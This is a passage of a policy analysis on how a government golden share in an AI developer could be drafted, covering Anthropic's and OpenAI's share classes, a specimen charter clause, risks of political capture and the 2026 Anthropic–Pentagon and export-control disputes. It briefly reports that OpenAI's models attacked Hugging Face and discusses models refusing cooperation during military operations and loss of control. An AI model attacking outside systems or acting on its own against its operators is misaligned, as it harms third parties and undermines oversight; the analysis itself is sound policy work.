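### What had come of the plans by December 2026

As of the latest reports, the voluntary plan had not produced a stake in a leading American developer. In mid-June the administration had made no decision, and Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. In July a person familiar with the 5% offer told Axios the talks were very preliminary. According to Axios, a deal would probably also need an act of Congress, because the government took its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, which does not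 cover AI labs.

In July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the Trump administration. Around the start of October, TIME asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he replied "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Wu's article of 5 November still describes Altman's offer and Sanders's bill as proposals. Anthropic went public later that month, so a government stake in it would now affect stock market investors as well as its founders and early backers.

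The government did get commitments from the companies by other means. CoinGape reported that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others met Trump at the end of September and signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security.

Sanders's bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) had called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Sanders or an ally could reintroduce it with better prospects. Trump has said that the two men's economic ideas "aren't that far apart", but a voluntary 5% stake is very different from a compulsory 50% one. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him.

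## How would a government special share in an AI developer have to be written?

Sanders's bill and the voluntary plans of 2026 contain no wording for a free-standing veto, so a drafter would have to start from existing special shares. U.S. Steel's charter is one model. AI developers have also created special share classes for a trust, a nonprofit and a group of founders.

### The special shares AI developers already have

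Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the securities regulator in October ahead of the company's stock market listing, describes five classes of share. Public investors hold Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N, mostly for business partners, normally has no vote, and Class E gives employees a vote on a few matters. Class T lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors. Class F belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

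Class T and Class F look much like golden shares. Each consists of a single share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, and neither pays a dividend. But the Trust has to act by replacing directors until the board does what it wants. It cannot forbid a merger or a model release, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Replacing directors is slower than a veto but reaches further, because a board can order more security spending or stop a training run. OpenAI's Class N gives its nonprofit both veto power and the power to replace directors.

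| Share | Holder | Directors it chooses | Veto | How the power can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority | None | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
| Anthropic Class F | The co-founders' company | The rest, with 50.1% of the votes | Can defeat any general shareholder vote | Ends after most co-founders leave |
| OpenAI Class N | OpenAI's nonprofit | All | Mission, sales of material assets, most new voting shares | The nonprofit's board can give it up |
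| U.S. Steel Class G | US government | One | The list in the charter | The government can agree to change the charter |

The last column matters most to a drafter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, because with the employees' votes they can override the Trust. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board alone decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares, under the agreement with the California Attorney General. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission gains control of Class T. The directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A government share needs the same kind of planning, because a different government will hold it ten years later.

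### Who should hold the share, and in which company?

The president could use the share fastest, since one person can answer within hours, though Trump has already delegated his U.S. Steel veto to a Commerce Department official. But naming the president as holder would make vetoes harder to challenge in court. Companies usually challenge arbitrary federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) does not cover the president. Courts have not settled how far that exemption extends to officials using powers the president has delegated.

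A department is clearly subject to the Act and has staff. The Commerce Department also houses the government's main AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But it promotes American exports and negotiates with the companies over chips and tariffs, so it would have other favours to trade with them.

A board of technical specialists could hold the government's special share in a private AI developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such a board for a project run by the government itself, and Congress would give it legal power to approve or refuse new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. However, since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect the heads of agencies from dismissal, so a president might be able to replace board members who refused to cooperate.

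Several governments could hold the veto jointly, in which case the number of refusals needed to block a release would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments each wrongly refuse one harmless release in ten, independently of one another. If one refusal is enough, 41% of harmless releases are blocked. If two are needed, only 8% are. But the two-refusal rule also stops fewer dangerous releases. If each government recognises a dangerous release 60% of the time, the two-refusal rule stops 91% of them, compared with 99% under the one-refusal rule. Allied governments share intelligence and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller in practice.

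Choosing which company should issue the share is simple at Anthropic or OpenAI, where the parent does little except AI. It is hard at Google, because a share in the parent would involve the government in search and advertising, but if only the AI unit issued the share, the parent could move the model weights to a sister company. Beijing avoided this problem at ByteDance by buying into a subsidiary that held licences the business needed. American developers have no such licences, so the parent should issue the share, and the share's terms should cover only a short list of acts by the parent or any company it controls.

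### Which acts, and what grounds for refusal?

The veto should cover four acts: a change of control, a transfer of model weights to outsiders, the release of a model that has failed a safety test, and the removal of safeguards such as Class T or Class N shares. The developer should only have to report training runs and internal use, because a veto over those would make the government a manager of the company.

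U.S. Steel's charter forbids the company to close or idle a plant without government consent. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a veto over withdrawing a model or pausing a training run, which would let an official keep a system running after the company's staff had decided it was dangerous. The terms of an AI share should leave out any such veto and expressly bar the holder from using the share that way.

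The European Court's requirement of a genuine and sufficiently serious threat is a good starting point for the grounds of refusal, together with the Italian rule that a government should try conditions first. American law gives a further reason to make the grounds specific, because the government may not grant a benefit on condition that the recipient gives up a constitutional right. *Tools of Statecraft*, the Harvard Law Review article on U.S. Steel, found no such right at stake in that company's terms, but an AI developer could argue that what its model writes is protected speech, or at least that its own choices in training the model are. An open-ended veto over releases would let an official punish a company for its model's political answers, so the clause should rule out such punishment.

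### Deadlines, information and review

If the government does not answer a request for consent, the effect of its silence should depend on the act. Silence should count as consent to a share purchase, because a later order can make a foreign fund that buys too many shares sell them, but as refusal of a transfer of model weights, because a copy that has reached another country cannot be recovered. A company should be able to go to court over silence as well as over a refusal, so that the government has a reason to answer promptly.

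The holder also has to know enough to use its time well. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests three triggers for a report: a regular date, a set increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and the appearance of a listed capability. According to the same paper, companies' safety frameworks already use the second trigger, with OpenAI repeating its evaluations at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If a company's effective compute grew tenfold in a year, the OpenAI rule would produce three reports and the Google DeepMind rule one. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends setting the reporting threshold well below the pause threshold, which would give an outside holder time to form a view before the company asked for consent.

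Emergencies need a faster reporting channel. In its first year, CRITIC, the American intelligence system for critical messages, cut the time urgent news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. But a reporting deadline starts only when the company notices the incident, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

It is easy to require the government to publish its reasons for using the share, unless the share results from a foreign investment review. The law on those reviews imposes confidentiality, so U.S. Steel's agreement with the government is secret, although the company's charter is public. Any rule the public needs to see should therefore be in the charter.

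Court review is harder to provide for, because a company cannot sue a federal official as easily as it could another shareholder. Contract claims against the US government usually go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an official to consent. A company that wants to release its model needs such an order quickly, and only a statute can reliably give a court the power to issue one and a deadline for deciding.

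### Expiry and protection against amendment

AI changes quickly, so a veto list written in 2026 will probably be out of date by 2031. A fixed end date for the share would force somebody to rewrite the list, but it would also let a buyer wait for the share to expire, as Ford could have done at Jaguar. A renewal vote in Congress is a reasonable compromise for an AI developer, since the company could not count on the share expiring.

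The government's powers could also be phased in, beginning with notice and information rights and adding the veto once its testers had enough staff to use it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how Anthropic similarly gave its Trust the power to elect a growing number of directors over time.

Article VI of U.S. Steel's charter has the best short wording to prevent the company from avoiding the veto by amending its charter. The company may not do the listed things "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", according to the text Techdirt reproduces. The list must also include the article itself and its definitions, as it does at BAE Systems. For an AI developer, the definition of a covered model is the most likely to become outdated. A threshold set at a fixed amount of training computation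 would miss a smaller model that was just as capable, so the holder needs power to update the threshold within limits the charter sets.

### Four ways to get the share

A company can consent to the share. Anthropic's board and founders could probably create the new class of shares on their own, while OpenAI would need its nonprofit's approval for most new voting shares. Consent also removes nearly all the legal risk because, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* observes, a company that agreed to a stake is unlikely to sue over it. The main statutory limit is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which requires an agency to have specific authority from Congress to acquire a corporation that will act as an agency. One veto share and one director should be within that limit, but a government that took over the power of Anthropic's Class T stock to elect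 most of the board would be much closer to exceeding it.

Companies rarely consent without inducement or pressure. OpenAI first proposed that its directors would at most balance the charitable mission against shareholders' interests. According to Not For Private Gain, it put the mission first in its charter because the attorneys general required it, using their authority under state law over a charity's assets. No other leading developer has a charity as its parent.

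The government could demand a special share as a condition on foreign investment. It got its U.S. Steel share this way, but the former Justice Department reviewer David Plotinsky told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the government. The statute allows conditions that reduce a risk arising "as a result of the covered transaction". A foreign takeover of an AI developer would be a covered transaction. A Gulf fund's purchase of 2% without a board seat or access to technology probably would not be, and even if it were, a veto over every future model would be hard to connect to that purchase. Courts might accept the connection anyway, because the president defines the security concern. The government could not use this method on a developer with only American investors.

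The government could make a special share a condition of public money or contracts. Few laws expressly let it take equity, but several are worded loosely enough to permit this. Lawfare's article lists the CHIPS Act, which the administration used for the Intel deal, and Title III of the Defense Production Act, which seems to be the basis for the MP Materials deal and allows purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law". A court might still object that such a large change needs clear authorization from Congress. The Biden administration considered taking equity in chipmakers but decided against it, partly because most would have refused the money and kept building in Asia.

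AI developers are in an even better position to refuse. Anthropic had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's account of the filing, so a grant would not tempt it much, though access to federal land, electricity or defence contracts might.

When the insurer AIG was close to collapse in 2008, the government demanded 79.9% of the company in return for an emergency loan. A large shareholder sued. The trial judge ruled in 2015 that the government had no authority to demand the stake, but awarded nothing because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court held that the claim belonged to AIG, so the shareholder could not bring it. An AI developer's outside investors would face the same obstacle if they sued over a special share.

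Congress could pass a statute ordering every developer above some size to issue the share. The statute would supply the legal authority that President Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952, a seizure the Supreme Court struck down. The government might owe compensation, though, because the Constitution requires it to pay for private property it takes.

The closest precedent may be *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of the crop it took under a marketing programme. The government had argued that the growers accepted the programme by choosing to sell raisins, but the Court rejected this because selling raisins is not a special privilege. It distinguished an earlier case in which companies had to hand over safety data in return for permission to sell pesticides, which are hazardous.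 The government would argue that a frontier model is more like a pesticide. That argument is reasonable if the share only lets the government block dangerous releases, but weak if it also covers where the company has its headquarters.

The share itself would be worth a dollar, but if the veto lowered the value of a trillion-dollar developer by 4%, the owners would claim $40 billion. At Anthropic, most of the claim would rest on delayed products, because the founders' 50.1% already keeps hostile bidders away and the lost takeover premium would be small. Congress would face a lawsuit if it used a share to delay products. If it passed a law requiring a licence to release a model, the government would probably owe the owners nothing for the same delays, since drug companies receive no compensation while they wait for approval.

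### A specimen clause

The clause below is for a Delaware parent company and assumes Congress has set up a testing office. "Covered Model" means a model above a capability or computing threshold that the office publishes, and "Covered Weights" means the weights of a Covered Model. "Listed Test" means a safety test, with a pass mark, that the office published at least 90 days earlier.

1. The Corporation issues one Class S share to the Office. The share carries no dividend and no vote for directors. The Office may transfer it only to a public body that takes over its duties by law.
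2. Neither the Corporation nor any company it controls may do the following without the Office's written consent, directly or by amendment, merger, consolidation, licence or otherwise:
   - (a) merge, or issue or sell shares, so that foreign persons acting together hold more than 15% of the votes;
   - (b) give anyone outside the Corporation's control a copy of Covered Weights or the means to make one;
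   - (c) offer a Covered Model to customers if the model, with the safeguards it will have in use, has failed a Listed Test or has not taken it;
   - (d) remove or weaken the rights of any class of shares that protects the Corporation's public benefit purpose;
   - (e) change this Article or its definitions.
3. Foreign persons acting together who hold more than 15% of the votes, directly or through others, may not cast the excess without consent.
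4. The Corporation must give 30 days' notice of an act listed in paragraph 2, with its full terms and any test results. It must report within 24 hours if a Covered Model fails a Listed Test, even if the Corporation plans only internal use.
5. The Office may refuse only if the act poses a genuine and serious threat to national security or public safety that no condition would adequately reduce. It may not refuse because of opinions a model expresses or in order to favour a competitor.
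6. The Office must answer within 30 days. Silence counts as consent under 2(a) and as refusal in every other case.
7. The Office must publish its reasons within 30 days of deciding, omitting only secrets. The Corporation may challenge a refusal or silence in the court that Congress names, which must rule within 60 days.
8. An act without consent is void. The Corporation must recover or destroy any copy of Covered Weights it has supplied.
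9. The Office may not use this share to make the Corporation train, release or keep offering a model.
10. The share expires after five years unless Congress renews it. The Corporation then redeems it for $1.

Paragraph 7 works only if a statute repeats it, because a company's charter cannot give a federal court jurisdiction.

### Three cases

*A foreign takeover.* A foreign state fund agrees to acquire a developer by merger. Paragraph 2(a) applies, the Office refuses and gives its reasons, and the merger has no legal effect. The fund then buys 24% of the shares on the stock market through four partnerships that hold 6% each. Paragraph 2 does not apply to these purchases because the company itself has done nothing, but paragraph 3 removes the votes on 9% of the company's shares.

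The Office has to find out that the partnerships belong together. American rules make investors in listed companies disclose holdings above 5%, so five partnerships with 4.8% each might escape notice unless they admitted to acting as a group. The clause works reasonably well here, but the government hardly needs it, because CFIUS could have stopped the merger without a share. Somebody who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still have only 49.9% of the general votes and could not choose most of the directors.

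*A copy of the weights licensed abroad.* A developer wants to install its model in a data centre that a foreign cloud company owns and runs. The cloud company could copy the weights, so the developer needs consent under 2(b). The Office might agree on condition that the weights stay encrypted on machines only the developer can unlock. By design, the developer would need no consent if it kept the weights at home and served the foreign customers over the internet.

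But if the developer's own subsidiary ran the foreign data centre, 2(b) would not apply, because the copy would never leave the company's control. The local government could still seize the building. A drafter could close this gap by covering the location of the weights, but the company would then have to make a request for every new overseas site.

Paragraph 8 is the weakest part of the clause. The developer can demand the copy back, but nobody can prove that the foreign company didn't keep another. Export controls deter better because they carry criminal penalties and can apply to the recipient and individual employees as well as the company. The Commerce Department also showed in June 2026 that it could impose them on specific models.

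*A model that fails a safety test.* A developer's new model fails a Listed Test because it gives too much help with a biological weapon. The developer reports the failure within a day, adds a filter that blocks such questions, and runs the test again. If the filtered version passes, the developer can release it without asking for consent, because 2(c) applies to the model with its safeguards. If it fails again, the developer can ask for consent, and the Office has 30 days to find a condition that would make the release safe enough, such as limiting access to vetted laboratories.

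This is the best case for the share, but it depends entirely on the test. The Institute for Security and Technology says researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development, so there is no test yet for a model to fail. Definitions also take a long time to settle. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not decided which incidents count. Even if a model failed the test, the company could keep using it internally, and the Office would know but could not stop it. A rival in which the government held no special share could also release an equally dangerous model the same week.

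### Compared with a testing law

That rival is the main reason to prefer a statute for controlling releases. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and developers would have to publish the findings and their response. Federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, which would penalise developers that want government customers.

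Eight days later Anthropic published its own framework alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the framework and essay propose testing modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails the tests.

A special share cannot give the government the power to reverse a decision, because a veto applies only when the company proposes to act. If researchers discover six months after a release that users can get the model to design a virus, the Office has no proposal to veto. A regulator could order the model offline. It could also fine developers and apply the same rules to all of them, including a new one that had never issued a share. Those rules would go through public notice and comment, which the Institute for Security and Technology sees as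 protection against regulators and companies settling matters between themselves.

OpenAI's version would give the government less power over a release than the specimen clause does, and would rely partly on a new industry of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a testing team inside government might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

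The share is more useful for decisions about the company itself. A testing agency would have no reason to review a charter amendment, and foreign investment law does not apply when an American company buys a developer or when founders vote to abolish a trust. Paragraph 2(d) would cover those votes. At OpenAI, the paragraph would need an extra line because the nonprofit could give up its Class N shares without the company doing anything.

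Congress could also write that protection into a statute. Until it does, a government can get a special share by agreement within weeks, but only from a developer willing to accept a restraint its competitors do not have.

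## Who ends up using the veto, and for whose benefit?

Even a well-drafted golden share is held by an official with other concerns, such as an election, a budget or a contract with the same company. Capture is the use of a public power to benefit the officials, party or companies close to it instead of to serve its stated purpose. A state-held veto can be captured through an official's ambitions, through favours to the company, or because one government body has too many roles.

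### Three ways to misuse a veto

An official can use a veto for personal or party ends without mentioning them. Suppose an AI developer needs consent to sell a block of shares, and the official dislikes how its chatbot answers questions about the president. He can leave the request unanswered until the company works out his objection. The U.S. Steel golden share could be misused this way because the company's charter names Donald Trump and sets no test for refusing consent.

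The veto can also create political problems for its holder. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the golden share had put Trump in a difficult position. Voters will blame a president for a plant closure he could have stopped, so he may refuse closures that make sense.

The company can also benefit from the veto. A government that blocks a plant's closure makes itself responsible for the plant. The company can then ask for a subsidy, a tariff or a contract to keep it running, and the official who blocked the closure will find it hard to say no. The company has a lot to gain and will lobby hard, while the cost is spread across taxpayers or customers who barely notice it.

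In *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, Tierney (2025) sees this kind of capture in the government's 9.9% stake in Intel. The government used $5.7 billion in unpaid grants, which Intel would have received only as it met milestones, to buy shares instead. It also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion and promised to vote with Intel's management on nearly everything. Tierney is right that the government lost its main means of making Intel build factories, but it got shares that have since risen a great deal. With a golden share, by contrast, the government gets control but no money changes hands, so a company has to win favours separately.

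Combining the roles of customer and regulator causes trouble even when nobody is corrupt. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys elsewhere, and a regulator has to show that a company broke a rule. A government body that is both can use its regulatory powers to win a contract dispute, and a golden share would give it another way to apply pressure. The US Commerce Department already enforces the tariffs that protect U.S. Steel, exercises Trump's veto over its plants, tests AI models and controls their export.

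### Why the record is nearly empty

A company that expects the government to veto a plan rarely applies for approval. A formal refusal might reveal the plan to rivals and would annoy an official whose help the company may need later. So an executive phones the official first. If the official objects, the company changes or drops the plan, and nobody writes down a request, a refusal or a reason. This leaves courts with no decision to review and journalists with no document to request.

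Suppose that in one year a company considers 20 plans that need government consent, and the official who decides dislikes six of them. After some phone calls, the company drops five and submits the other 15, of which the official refuses one. The public record shows one refusal in 15 requests, or 7%, but the official stopped six plans out of 20, or 30%. If the company had dropped all six, the record would look the same as if the official had never objected to anything.

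Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told reporters in June 2026 that the government and U.S. Steel had "always worked it out" and that the answer had always been more production, jobs and growth, according to CBS News. Nobody outside those conversations can check what the company had wanted to do instead.

The table compares what is publicly known in seven countries. Italy's row concerns its statutory golden power, and the others concern shares.

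| Country | Known formal vetoes | Reasons | What the public can see | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None, or one if the 1996 decision on the power generators counts | Ministers explained the main decisions to Parliament | Articles of association, but no full list of uses | European judges struck down the BAA share in 2003 |
| France | None known | The minister may refuse a purchase only to protect the interests behind the share | The decree creating each share | European judges struck down the Elf share in 2002 |
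| Italy | Two in 2025, among 903 notifications | A brief reason for each use | A yearly report naming the parties | Judges have annulled some conditions |
| Brazil | None in shareholders' minutes from 2017 to April 2021 | The government called its Embraer veto discretionary | Company bylaws | Judges suspended the Boeing deal twice, and higher judges overturned them within days |
| Portugal | One, over Vivo in 2010 | In court, Portugal defended the shares as protecting telephone service in a crisis | The veto, which followed a shareholders' vote | European judges ruled against the shares about a week later |
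| China | Unknown | Unknown | Company registers and some filings, but not the private agreements | None known |
| United States | None confirmed, though Trump claimed one at Granite City | The charter sets no test | The charter, but not the security agreement | None so far on the share |

R Street asserts that governments with golden shares "consistently intervene". The table gives this claim little support, since it lists very few formal vetoes. It cannot refute the claim either, because it omits cases where the threat of a veto was enough. The French entry is the least certain, as there seems to be no official list of refusals.

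Italy's record is the most informative because companies must notify the government before completing a deal, and the yearly report covers conditions as well as vetoes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government holds no special share in Anthropic, but its 2026 dispute with the company is the best-documented case of a government mixing its roles in dealing with an AI developer.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude was too unreliable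 for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats make more sense as pressure, since they contradict each other by treating the company as both dangerous and essential.

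On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

That complaint is serious, because a supplier's terms could get in the way of an operation. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. But the Pentagon could have solved the problem by changing suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

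Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair process and broken the supply chain statute. She relied heavily on the government's own documents. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about their contract talks, "I think we are very close here."

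The Pentagon had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines a risk more broadly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under that law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a hostile motive on Anthropic's part, only that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, at the cost of lives. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

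According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found no connection between the exclusion and Anthropic's public advocacy, and thought the Pentagon was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction still covers the wider measures. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

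Two courts thus reached opposite views of the government's motive from the same events, even though the president and a cabinet member had announced their reasons on social media. An official who misused a special share in a phone call would leave far less evidence.

### June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary 30-day preview. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the preview covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The government also helps developers choose the trusted partners who get early access. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release, and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

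The NSA judges which models are dangerously good at hacking, and it is also a customer. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, it was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The NSA knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, but that expertise also gives it a use for models that hack well, which creates a conflict of interest.

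The government imposed the 12 June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without waiting for the voluntary scheme. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick signed the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

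Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the statement, officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down, and officials may have had classified information. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business had raised the alarm, and concludes that agencies and companies improvised the decision together.

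No public information links the order to the Pentagon dispute, but outsiders cannot rule out a link without seeing the order or the evidence for it.

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and Lutnick reportedly warned Altman by phone not to release the model without approval, according to Tom's Hardware. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's own tests had not put the model in the company's most dangerous category for hacking, according to Fortune (2026).

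The restrictions ended about two weeks later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official then disputed that the administration had given OpenAI any clearance, because none was necessary. The executive order did not require clearance. If the reports of Lutnick's call are correct, the government exercised a veto it did not officially have, and OpenAI had no decision it could appeal.

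### The case for an official veto

Supporters of government control can fairly ask who else should decide. American voters can replace a president, but they cannot remove Anthropic's founders, who control a majority of its general votes, or the investors in any AI company. Axios reported that Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". In its protest against the June order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statute.

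Elections are a blunt check, though, because voters choose a president on dozens of issues. Voters can also punish the misuse of a veto only if they hear about it, so the argument works much better for a published power than for private pressure over the phone. Tierney, writing from the left, wants the state's role in companies to be "visible, contestable, and accountable", and a special share could provide that.

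Under the specimen clause from the previous section, the government could have blocked GPT-5.6 only if the model had failed a published test or had not taken it. The government would also have had to publish its reasons. This would have been more orderly than what happened in June, but not faster. The deadlines for the government's answer and a court ruling add up to three months, while OpenAI waited about two weeks. Most companies would rather accept a quiet two-week delay than spend three months winning a public case. They therefore have their own reasons to prefer informal phone calls, and a formal procedure will replace those calls only if it is quick.

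A special share also leaves the government's other powers in place. At U.S. Steel the vetoes are in a public charter, yet Lutnick still prefers informal conversation. That charter has no test or deadline, so it is weak evidence of how a well-drafted share would work. But even a well-drafted share would not stop an official from also threatening export controls. A share is cleaner than informal pressure only if it replaces some of that pressure, which would probably take an act of Congress.

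Unpredictable pressure also hurts the government. The Cairo Review argues that each new intervention makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who worry that Washington might switch off an American model.

### Which safeguards have worked?

End dates have the best record. The special shares in Britain's regional electricity companies expired without any minister having to give up a power, while the government went on using its shares in the generators, which had no end date.

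Courts have been an effective check on governments when they had documents to examine. Italian judges annulled the conditions on the software company Cedacri, and Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's memorandum with its emails. But courts are often too slow to save a deal, as UniCredit found.

Procedural duties have a mixed record. The supply chain statute that Lin applied requires the Pentagon to consult its procurement officials, find in writing that milder measures would not be enough, and explain itself to Congress. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors, and Lin held that they mattered. Under the other law, the appeals court agreed that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory steps but called this harmless. The special share's terms should therefore state that a refusal without the required steps has no effect, so that the company does not have to prove it would otherwise have received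 consent.

Publication has worked in Italy, but it starts only when a company files. A duty to log and publish every conversation about a listed decision would cover the phone calls too. No golden share seems to include such a duty, and it would depend on the honesty of the two people talking, who may both prefer to keep the conversation private.

Separating the veto from the government's other roles is largely untested. In France, the economy minister who can use the Engie veto belongs to a government that owns almost a quarter of the company, and in Washington one department holds both the steel veto and the export controls. An independent office that bought no AI, owned no shares with a financial return and negotiated no tariffs would have fewer other interests to trade the veto against, but it would also have less influence with the agencies that do these things.
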